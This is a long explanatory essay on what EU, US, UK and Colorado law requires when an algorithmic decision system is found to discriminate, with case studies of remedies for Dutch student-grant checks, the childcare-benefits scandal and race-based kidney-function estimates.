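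The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how these rules might apply to discrimination. Under the draft, an AI system can indirectly cause harm even when a person makes the final decision. For example, recruitment software does so if it discards qualified candidates because of their gender and the employer looks only at those who remain. The draft also mentions a lending model that repeatedly rejects people from mainly minority neighbourhoods because it uses postcodes.

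The draft's most important proposal would require reports only for breaches that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale. *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, takes this to exclude one-off and minor cases. The Commission argues that without this limit, authorities would receive many reports that need no action.

That aim is sensible, but the text of the Act only partly supports it. The definition uses the word "serious" for harm to health, property or the environment and for disruption of infrastructure, but not for breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission replies that the whole duty concerns serious incidents. A court could as easily conclude that the legislators regarded any breach of these rights as serious.

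Requiring harm on a large scale could also leave faults that affect small groups unreported. Only one person from Alexa's university applied this year, so the scoring system may have harmed only her. The Commission's examples suggest a better test, because they describe what the system does rather than how many people it has affected. One is a recruitment system that excludes candidates based on ethnicity or gender. If a fault would affect everyone from Alexa's university who ever applies, the provider should report it even if the monitor has found only one victim.

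A deployer that identifies a serious incident must also report it immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authority. The European Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within that time, the draft would have the deployer take over the provider's duties, including the investigation. A small employer could hardly investigate a model whose inner workings it can't inspect, so its contract with the provider should name someone who will reply within 24 hours.

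It is unclear when these periods start in cases of unfairness. The date of an injury caused by a machine is clear, but evidence of a gap between groups builds up over months, and whether the gap breaches the law may depend on a justification that nobody has examined yet. An alarm alone probably doesn't count as awareness of an incident, but a deployer that lets alarms pile up unread would have trouble claiming that it didn't know. Deployers should record when they started an inquiry, what they found and the day they concluded that a breach was likely.

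While investigating, the provider must also tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is in Article 73 of the Act itself, and the draft adds examples such as updating the components involved, overwriting training data, changing log files or switching off monitoring tools. The provider can still meet its duty to correct faults immediately, because it needs only to inform the authorities, not to wait for their permission. It can send an incomplete report in the morning and install the correction in the afternoon. It can suspend the system before reporting, because suspension doesn't alter it. As in any pause, the provider should keep an exact copy of the old version.

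Suppose all these rules applied and Unica confirmed on a Monday that the software lowers the score of everyone from Alexa's university. Unica would suspend the software that day and, if it judged this to be a serious incident, tell the provider and the authority by Tuesday. The provider would have to send its own report within about two weeks at most. The authority would have to inform the equality body and take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving that report.

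The law requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months of logs will often be far too little, because it can take years of decisions to establish a gap between groups. Data protection law limits how long a deployer can keep personal data, but proving or ruling out discrimination is a good reason to keep some of it.

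No final version of the guidance appears to have been published by December 2026, although the Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice, presented the draft on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November. Later in November, the Commission listed the guidance as under preparation in its proposal to amend the Act. The 24-hour limits and the exclusion of small cases are therefore only proposals, and even a final version would not bind the courts.

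### When the EU duties begin

Most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which delayed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, lending and admissions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as hospital software that reads scans. The law firm Cooley (2026) says the main reason was that technical standards were late. Many countries had also been slow to set up their authorities.

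The delay covers the duties to suspend and correct systems in Articles 26 and 20. It doesn't explicitly include the articles on incident reports and official orders, which are in a different chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, for instance, gives 2 August 2026 as that article's starting date. That date is formally correct, but the duty to report covers only high-risk systems, and the regulation also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A provider can't easily have a duty to report incidents in a category that doesn't legally exist yet, so the duty probably has no practical effect on hiring or lending software before December 2027.

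Many systems will be exempt even then. If a high-risk system is on the market or in use before the new rules start, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that sold one copy in 2027 can keep selling that model unchanged in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

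This exemption gives providers who find unfairness in an older system a reason to prefer small patches, even when a redesign would work better. Replacing the target that a model predicts, as the American hospital score needed, would probably count as a significant change of design and bring the system under the full rules, including a formal compliance assessment. The system would stay exempt if the provider left the fault in place, and probably also if it only corrected one wrong entry in a ranking table.

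### What EU law already requires

The EU's equality directives already prohibit discrimination, so an operator that finds it in December 2026 can't wait for the AI Act. The directives cover all the main protected characteristics in employment, but fewer outside it. In education and housing, for example, they prohibit racial discrimination but leave age discrimination to national law. They require the operator to stop discriminating, but not to report to an authority, and it can face a claim if it doesn't stop. Under two directives from 2024, member states had until June 2026 to give equality bodies stronger powers to look into cases and go to court.

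The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds duties for whoever decides how and why to use personal data, which is usually the deployer. The deployer must use the data fairly and assess risky uses in advance. If the risk changes, for example because a monitor finds a fairness gap, the deployer must review that assessment. If a high risk would remain despite safeguards, the deployer must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. The authority can limit or ban the use of the data, temporarily or permanently, which amounts to ordering the deployer to restrict or stop the system.

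The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches doesn't normally apply to an unfair system, because a breach in this sense is a security failure, such as a leak or an accidental deletion. The duty to report a breach can apply alongside duties arising from unfairness if, for example, an intruder has altered applicants' files and the altered files have produced discriminatory scores.

The 2026 regulation's new Article 4a already lets providers and deployers use sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The article does not require deployers to look for bias.

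It also can't pass the data on to other parties. A university that finds a gap between ethnic groups can't use this provision to send the provider a list of applicants with their ethnicity. It can send the rates for each group, the number of people in each, and the files that show the fault, after removing ethnicity from them. The duty to delete the data could cause trouble later if rejected applicants bring claims and need it as evidence. The university would then need another legal basis for keeping it.

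### Colorado's abandoned reporting duty

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that came closer than the AI Act to requiring reports of unfairness itself. It would have required deployers to notify the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a high-risk system had caused "algorithmic discrimination". A developer that learned of such discrimination from its own tests, or from a credible report by a deployer, would have had to warn the attorney general and all its known customers, also within 90 days.

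If operators have a duty only once they discover discrimination, they have an incentive not to look for it. The law was meant to prevent this by requiring deployers to review each system for discrimination at least once a year. Companies objected to the cost and to the vagueness of the duties. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026, then repealed it in May, before it took effect.

The replacement applies from 1 January 2027 and relies mainly on the people affected to challenge decisions. Deployers must tell them when software plays a material part in an important decision, explain unfavourable results, and let them correct their data and ask for human review. Developers must tell their customers about the system's uses and limits. The attorney general enforces these rules, but nobody has to report discrimination to that office any more.

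This change matters most for gaps between groups. An applicant can correct a wrong entry in her own file, but she can't see that the system refuses people like her twice as often as others. Under the old law, an operator that saw such a gap would have had to report it to an authority that could compare it with reports about other systems. Colorado's older civil rights law still prohibits discrimination, so the operator still has a reason to act on the gap.

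### When US federal agencies have to stop

US federal agencies have a rule that comes close to an automatic stop. If a "high-impact" AI system doesn't meet the requirements of Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, the agency must stop using it until it does. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place.

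However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's critical work. This test resembles the comparison with a fallback, since both depend on whether stopping would do more harm than continuing. But the agency that wants to keep the system also decides whether to grant the waiver.

An agency must stop using a system if a required safeguard is missing, but a finding of unfairness does not by itself trigger the stop. An agency could follow every required practice, find a large gap between groups and still comply, provided it documented how it dealt with the risk. The memorandum's 2024 predecessor specifically required agencies to look for algorithmic discrimination and reduce it, whereas M-25-21 covers effects on civil rights more generally. A new administration can rewrite such a memorandum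 without asking Congress, as this change shows.

### The UK's public sector equality duty

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires British public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality whenever they carry out their functions. The duty continues after an authority has bought a system, so it still applies when a monitor raises an alarm. Authorities have no deadline for reporting an unfair system, and they are not automatically required to stop using it.

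The leading case on automated systems is *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), in which Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of live facial recognition. The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached its duty because it had never checked, either itself or through someone independent, whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. The court reached this finding without clear evidence that the software was biased. The supplier had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court found that understandable, but held that it didn't relieve the police of their own duty.

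The ruling makes it risky for a public deployer to rely on the provider's assurances. It also affects which systems a deployer should buy, because an authority that can't test a system may be unable to use it lawfully. Critics of Essex Police's equality assessment made a similar point.

The duty sets strict requirements for how an authority decides but leaves it much freedom over the result. An authority that examines a gap carefully, considers the alternatives and keeps the system may have complied with section 149, even if a court would have decided differently, though the separate ban on discrimination still applies. DWP's assessment of its fraud model is the kind of document that the duty encourages, but an authority that ignores a weakness shown by its own figures is open to challenge. Challenges usually come through judicial review, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can also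 investigate and issue a compliance notice. Both are unlikely unless someone outside the authority knows about the gap.

Private companies have this duty only when they carry out public functions. A British bank or employer has to obey the ban on discrimination, but doesn't have to document that it thought about equality.

### Workday and the liability of vendors

The AI Act specifies which duties fall on providers and which on deployers. American courts must apply employment laws from the 1960s, which cover employers, employment agencies and their agents but were not written with software companies in mind. *Mobley v. Workday* has become the main test of whether these laws also cover the company that makes the software.

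Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's recruitment software and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Workday argues that it only supplies tools, while its customers set the criteria and decide whom to hire. In July 2024 the federal judge, Rita Lin, agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, but allowed Mobley to argue that it was the employers' agent. She reasoned that rejecting candidates is traditionally the employer's job, and that according to Mobley the employers had handed part of it to Workday's software. A company that supplies a spreadsheet does not take on any of that job, even if an employer uses the spreadsheet to sort applicants. In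 May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Both rulings concerned whether the claims could continue, and neither decided whether the software discriminates.

There is a good practical argument for making vendors responsible. The system described earlier, which approves 60 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another, takes about 300 pairs of decisions to expose. An employer that sees 30 pairs a year would need ten years. If the fault is in the shared software, a vendor with 100 such customers could pool their results and find it in about five weeks. Only the vendor can then correct it for all of them. If only employers are liable, vendors have less legal reason to look for such faults, even though they are better placed to find them.

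Workday has a point too, since a customer can make a sound tool discriminate by choosing a bad criterion, and a vendor can't check every choice. Judge Lin's test partly allows for this because it depends on what the employer has delegated. Cases where both contribute to the result are harder, for example when the employer sets a threshold and the vendor's model produces the scores. Unlike the AI Act, the American rules don't require the employer or the vendor to warn the other or an authority. The EEOC supported Mobley's argument about agents in a 2024 brief, but it no longer enforces the rule on disparate impact, so private lawsuits like this one will probably settle the question.

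### Who must do what, and when

The table leaves out duties to the people affected, except in Colorado, where those duties have replaced the report to the attorney general. "High-risk start date" means 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and lending, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, with the exemption for older systems described above.

| Who | When the duty arises | What they must do | How fast, and from when |
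|---|---|---|---|
| EU deployer | Reason to think that proper use may present an unacceptable risk | Suspend use; inform the provider or distributor and the authority | Without undue delay, from the high-risk start date |
| EU deployer | It identifies a serious incident | Inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately (24 hours in the draft guidance), from the high-risk start date |
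| EU provider | Reason to think that the system breaks the AI Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it; inform distributors and deployers | Immediately, from the high-risk start date |
| EU provider | It learns that such a system presents a risk | Investigate the causes; inform the authority | Immediately, from the high-risk start date |
| EU provider | Serious incident | Report it to the authority before altering the evidence; investigate and correct | Within 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for a widespread infringement; formally since 2 August 2026, in practice probably from the high-risk start date |
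| EU market surveillance authority | It finds that a risky system breaks the Act | Order correction, withdrawal or recall | The operator gets at most 15 working days; formally since 2 August 2026 |
| Organisation responsible for personal data in the EU | The risk to people changes | Review the impact assessment; consult the data protection authority if a high risk would remain | Already applies; consultation comes before the use of the data |
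| Any EU operator covered by equality law | Its system discriminates unlawfully | End the discrimination; no general duty to report it | Already applies |
| Colorado deployer | Software plays a material part in an important decision | Notify the person; explain unfavourable results; offer correction and human review | From 1 January 2027 |
| US federal agency | High-impact AI lacks a required safeguard | Stop using it until it complies, unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver | Since 3 April 2026 |
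| UK public authority | It decides whether to adopt, keep or change a system | Check for bias itself or through someone independent; give due regard to equality | Already applies, for as long as it uses the system |
| US employer, and possibly its software vendor | A selection method causes an unlawful disparity | Justify the method or change it; no general duty to report it | Already applies; the vendor's liability is in dispute |

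## Telling the people affected and reopening their decisions

Stopping a system protects only the people whose cases it has not yet decided. Even if a university suspended its scoring system, reported it to the authority and repaired it, Alexa's rejection would still stand. Old decisions can keep doing harm for years, for instance when someone is still paying off a fine that resulted from an unfair check.

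Most of these people can't know that anything went wrong. *Algorithmic Bias* (2026), by the Equal Opportunities Ombudsperson of Lithuania, points out that people rejected before an interview may not know that software filtered out their CV. A gap between groups is even harder to notice. The system from earlier examples approves 60 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B, so it rejects about ten more of every 100 applicants from group B than it would at group A's rate. All 50 rejected applicants get the same letter, and often the operator can't tell which ten would have been approved at group A's rate either.

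### What the law lets people ask for

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Alexa could learn that her university's ranking lowered her score, but not that the system treats everyone from there the same way. Like the duty to report incidents, this right depends on the postponed high-risk rules, so it probably won't help people refused a job or loan before December 2027.

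The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them, people can usually give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to review it. The right to human review doesn't apply if a member of staff really makes the decision, so a human rights expert quoted by the Equal Opportunities Ombudsperson of Lithuania goes too far in saying that EU law gives everyone a right to human intervention.

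People can also ask how an automated decision about them was made. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can't answer with just a complex formula. It suggested that the company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to what Unica's monitor calculates. People can claim compensation for a breach of the GDPR, but they have to show that it caused them actual damage.

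Discrimination law offers the most direct claim, but the claimant has to find some evidence first. Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin, applied twice for the same kind of job at a German company, which rejected her both times without an interview. The Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else, although a court could count the company's silence against it. Claimants also face time limits. In Britain, they normally have six months to bring a discrimination claim about a service. A court can extend that limit, but people who don't know about the unfairness won't ask for an extension.

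All these rights depend on somebody asking, and none creates a general duty to announce a bias that a monitor has found. The AI Act will require deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, but not that the system is unfair. The GDPR's duty to warn people about data breaches doesn't normally cover unfairness either. The GDPR's general principles of fairness and transparency might support a duty to disclose it, but they don't mention bias or set a deadline. So in most cases the operator has to decide whether to tell anyone.

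### Working out whose result was wrong

Suppose the university traces Alexa's low score to a wrong entry in its ranking table. It first has to establish when the entry was added and which versions of the software used it. It can't infer this from the date of the alarm. The Dutch probation service, for example, found that faults in OXREC dated back to the tool's launch. Say the entry was there for three years, and 90 of the 12,000 people who applied in that time came from the university listed in that entry.

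The next step is to score the old files again with only the fault removed. Using the newest version of the software would mix the effect of the correction with the effects of every other update. All 12,000 files are worth rerunning, because if scores depend on how applicants compare with each other, the correction can also change the scores of people from other universities.

Suppose 70 of the 90 stay on the same side of the threshold. Then the fault affected their scores but not their results. The other 20 should have gone through to the next round. If half of the applicants who reach that round are admitted, about ten of the 20 lost a place. A rerun can't show which ones, so somebody has to read the applications.

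For those 20, a new decision is the best remedy if it is still useful. If it comes too late, the university can offer money, even without knowing who would have got in. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), an English court upheld damages of £100 for a woman who had missed her chance to compete with 49 others for 12 acting engagements. The 70 whose results don't change may need only an explanation and an apology, unless the process itself harmed them. The university should normally let anyone who got in because of the fault keep their place, since they have built their plans on the offer.

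The letters should tell each person what went wrong, whether it changed their result, what the university will do next and what they have to do. A letter that only mentions "an issue with data quality" would tell Alexa none of this.

### Kidney patients who got waiting time back

American transplant hospitals had to carry out most of these steps for a simple formula that estimates how well a person's kidneys work from a blood test. For years, many versions of the formula raised the result for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier than they were. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the increase was 21 per cent in an early version and 16 per cent in a later one.

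Patients not yet on dialysis can start to collect waiting time once the estimate falls to 20. With an increase of 16 per cent, a Black patient got there only when the estimate without it had fallen to

$$\frac{20}{1.16} \approx 17.2$$

If that estimate fell by 2 points a year, the patient lost about 1.4 years. Someone whose kidneys failed more slowly lost more.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplant lists, banned the race-based calculation from 27 July 2022. Its board voted that December to correct the waiting times. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* sets out what hospitals had to do between 5 January 2023 and 3 January 2024: write to every kidney candidate before reviewing their lists, look for Black candidates who had lost waiting time, apply for corrections, and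 write to every candidate again with the outcome.

The first letter from the University of Michigan Health Transplant Center (2023) shows that an operator can write before it knows who is affected. It explains that the old calculation may have delayed some patients' placement on the list, that the hospital will look for the records, and that patients needn't do anything yet. It gives a number to call, including for anyone whose race is recorded wrongly on the list. Every candidate got a letter, so nobody was left out because of such an error. The letter uses many abbreviations and contains no apology, but a patient could act on it.

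By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had been credited with a median of 1.7 years of waiting time, according to a national study reported by HealthDay (2026). Black candidates' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, while the rate for other candidates did not change significantly. That is reassuring, but some other candidates may still have waited longer, because moving one person up a queue moves others down.

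The search for old records limited the benefits. Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black patients on the list of a Chicago hospital:

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received waiting time | 109 |
| No suitable laboratory records found | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| No longer on the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

About 32 per cent of Black candidates' listings nationally got a correction in the first year, according to CU Anschutz. Some of the others had probably lost no waiting time. But Rohan Khazanchi, who led the national study, suggests in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) that some hospitals had more resources than others to search for old test results. A patient could therefore miss a correction because the evidence was at a laboratory elsewhere. The policy also did nothing for people who died before it began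 or whose doctors never referred them.

### DUO: refunds when nobody can know the right result

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents, and some students lie about where they live. To catch them, DUO used software that scored students by age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. Staff then chose whom to investigate, and inspectors visited the addresses. In late June 2023 journalists reported that DUO mostly pursued students with a migration background. The education minister immediately stopped this way of selecting students.

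An outside investigation confirmed the pattern, and in March 2024 the minister concluded that the checks had indirectly discriminated, and apologised. In *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, the education ministry (Ministerie van OCW) describes a later analysis that found the software rated students with a non-European migration background as high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff picked them for a home visit six times as often.

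DUO could not correct this by rerunning the software. A new score would show whom it should have visited, but not where the students it visited were living at the time. Its only evidence of where they lived came from the visits, and in October 2024 a court threw out such evidence because of the discrimination. After so many years, DUO had no way to collect more.

In November 2024 the ministry therefore decided to cancel every fine and repayment demand from these checks between 2012 and June 2023, for about 10,000 people. It set aside €47 million for refunds and €14 million for running costs. DUO began the refunds in September 2025.

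Refunding everyone will give some money to people who did cheat, but the alternatives are worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that DUO had taken €4,700 from each of the 10,000 students and a quarter of them were innocent. Refunding everyone would cost €47 million and repay the 2,500 innocent students in full. Paying each student according to the chance that they were innocent would cost only about €12 million, but an innocent student would get back just €1,175. Asking students to prove where they lived ten years ago would mainly help those who kept their paperwork. DUO created the uncertainty, so it is fair that DUO should pay for it rather than the innocent students.

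The ministry went further in April 2026, when it accepted that the state was liable for the harm as well. Ministerie van OCW's *Schadeafhandeling na indirecte discriminatie controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2026) sets out three groups:

| Group | Number | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Visited, and fined or made to repay | About 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment |
| Visited only | About 12,000 | €500 |
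| Visited in trials from 2009 to 2012 | At most 4,000 | One of these offers, if they come forward |

People in the first group who choose an individual assessment give up the fixed offer and may end up with less, so the ministry will pay for independent legal help. The whole scheme should cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and run until 2030.

The case for compensating everyone is weaker than the case for refunding everyone. The MP Boomsma, in *Alleen schadevergoeding voor wie onterecht als fraudeur is aangemerkt*, objected that the plan would reward fraud and wanted compensation only for those wrongly accused. His objection fails for the €500, because even someone who committed fraud can object to a home visit that resulted from discrimination. The remaining €1,500 is harder to defend, because it mostly compensates for a penalty that some recipients deserved. But Boomsma's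 proposal would require DUO to tell the innocent from the guilty, which it can't do.

### Childcare benefits and the cost of delay

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and made them repay large sums. One of several causes was a risk model that particularly harmed migrant families and people with dual nationality. Sandra Palmen, now the minister in charge of the compensation, was a lawyer at the authority's benefits office in 2017. She advised it that year to compensate parents caught up in one of its fraud investigations, but it did not follow her advice.

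When the state did set up a general scheme, it relied largely on parents to register. About 69,500 had done so by the end of 2023, and two years later the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the Dutch parliament, shows that the state had turned away 14,805 of these victims, about a third, at a quick first check and recognised them only after a full assessment.

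Every recognised parent gets at least €30,000. For about 60 per cent of them, the full assessment added nothing to this minimum. The assessment still mattered for parents the first check had missed and for those who wanted to claim further damage, but the others waited a long time for the same amount.

The scheme had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, including €1.7 billion for this basic compensation. The rest included debt relief, other support and administration. Courts had ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide by a set date, and the office had missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

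The largest remaining task is compensating parents for further damage, such as lost income or a lost home. More than 20,000 parents had applied by June 2026, and their claims would have taken at least another 10 to 20 years under the original procedure (Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026)). Parents can now choose between a government website and a foundation that hears their story. Four in five choose the foundation, which takes about three times as long. It completes about 300 claims a month and needs to complete at least 675 (Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026)). Palmen told parliament in October that a year's delay would cost about €200 million, and the government expects to miss its target of finishing by the end of 2027 (Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*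 (2026)).

Paying in 2017 would not have avoided all of this, because much of the harm had already happened and few people knew how many families it affected. But delay increases the harm that has to be compensated and makes that harm harder to prove. The newspaper NRC reported in 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The Dutch Ministry of Finance calls this incorrect and says the surviving mailing records show only that the authority sent standard letters, not how parents responded. Checking whether parents were wrongly compensated would mean assessing everyone again, which the ministry refuses to do because it has promised parents certainty.

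### Who was told, how and how soon

| | Kidney patients | DUO students | Childcare-benefit parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First news of the remedy | A letter from their hospital | A letter of apology, after press reports | Mostly public announcements, after years of disputes |
| Who got it | Every candidate on the list | About 5,000 of nearly 25,000 selected for a visit | Anyone who followed the news; parents had to register |
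| How soon | Within about 17 months of the ban on the formula | About 10 months after the checks stopped | Years after the first internal advice to pay |
| What followed | Most corrections due by January 2024 | Refunds from September 2025, compensation until 2030 | Payments since 2020, with thousands of claims still open |

The hospitals could notify people more easily because they were already in touch with everyone on their lists. DUO sent its apology only to students whose data it could still use. It has no accurate list of those it visited during the trials, so it has to rely on its website to reach them. Keeping records after a system ends therefore affects who hears about a remedy as well as who can prove a claim.

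### Should people hear before the finding is certain?

Early notice may alarm people over nothing. A group monitor's alarm can turn out to be due to chance, and people who hear that a bank may have discriminated against them could remember the accusation better than the correction. But the operator can say what it doesn't know yet, as in the Michigan letter. Waiting also has risks, because people can lose their claims if an inquiry takes nine months and the time limit for a claim is six. An operator that wants to wait should at least promise not to rely on time limits that run out in the meantime.

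Lawyers may worry more about what a notice admits. When the minister apologised to DUO's students, an MP asked whether he had taken legal advice on the wording, according to the record of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The worry is realistic. In November 2024 only about 80 students had cases in progress and 23 had asked DUO to reopen old ones, yet the state decided to refund 10,000. The ministry even thought that the findings behind the apology were new facts that would oblige DUO to reconsider closed cases. Silence would probably have been cheaper, but only because thousands of people would not have known that they had a claim. That is a reason for a company's lawyers to choose the words carefully, not a reason to say nothing. (In England and Wales, a 2006 law provides that an apology does not by itself admit negligence or a breach of statutory duty.)

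Agencies that look for fraud also fear that cheats will learn how to avoid the checks, which is a good reason to keep the exact thresholds of a working system secret. But the people affected mainly need to know that the selection was unfair, when it happened and what they can do about it, and little of that helps a cheat. DUO had hardly anything to protect, since tests showed that age and type of education did not predict fraud well enough to justify using them. It also switched to random checks, which nobody can avoid by changing their profile.

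How early to tell people should depend on what they can still do with the information. Someone with an open application, a frozen payment or an appeal deadline next month should hear as soon as the operator has a serious reason to doubt the decision. The minister did something similar for DUO's students in July 2023, when he paused about 120 open cases and told parliament months before the investigation had finished, according to the Dutch government's website (Rijksoverheid, 2023). People whose cases closed years ago lose less by waiting a few weeks while the operator finds out whether the fault affected them.

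The operator should make a public announcement once it has confirmed a fault that could have affected people it hasn't identified, or has paused or withdrawn the system because it suspects unfairness. In the second case, it can announce the pause, what it suspects and when it expects to know, then publish its finding even if the system turns out to be fair. A mistake in one person's file needs only a letter to that person. If the operator has the addresses of people affected, its letters should reach them no later than the announcement, so that they don't first learn from a newspaper that they may have been treated unfairly.
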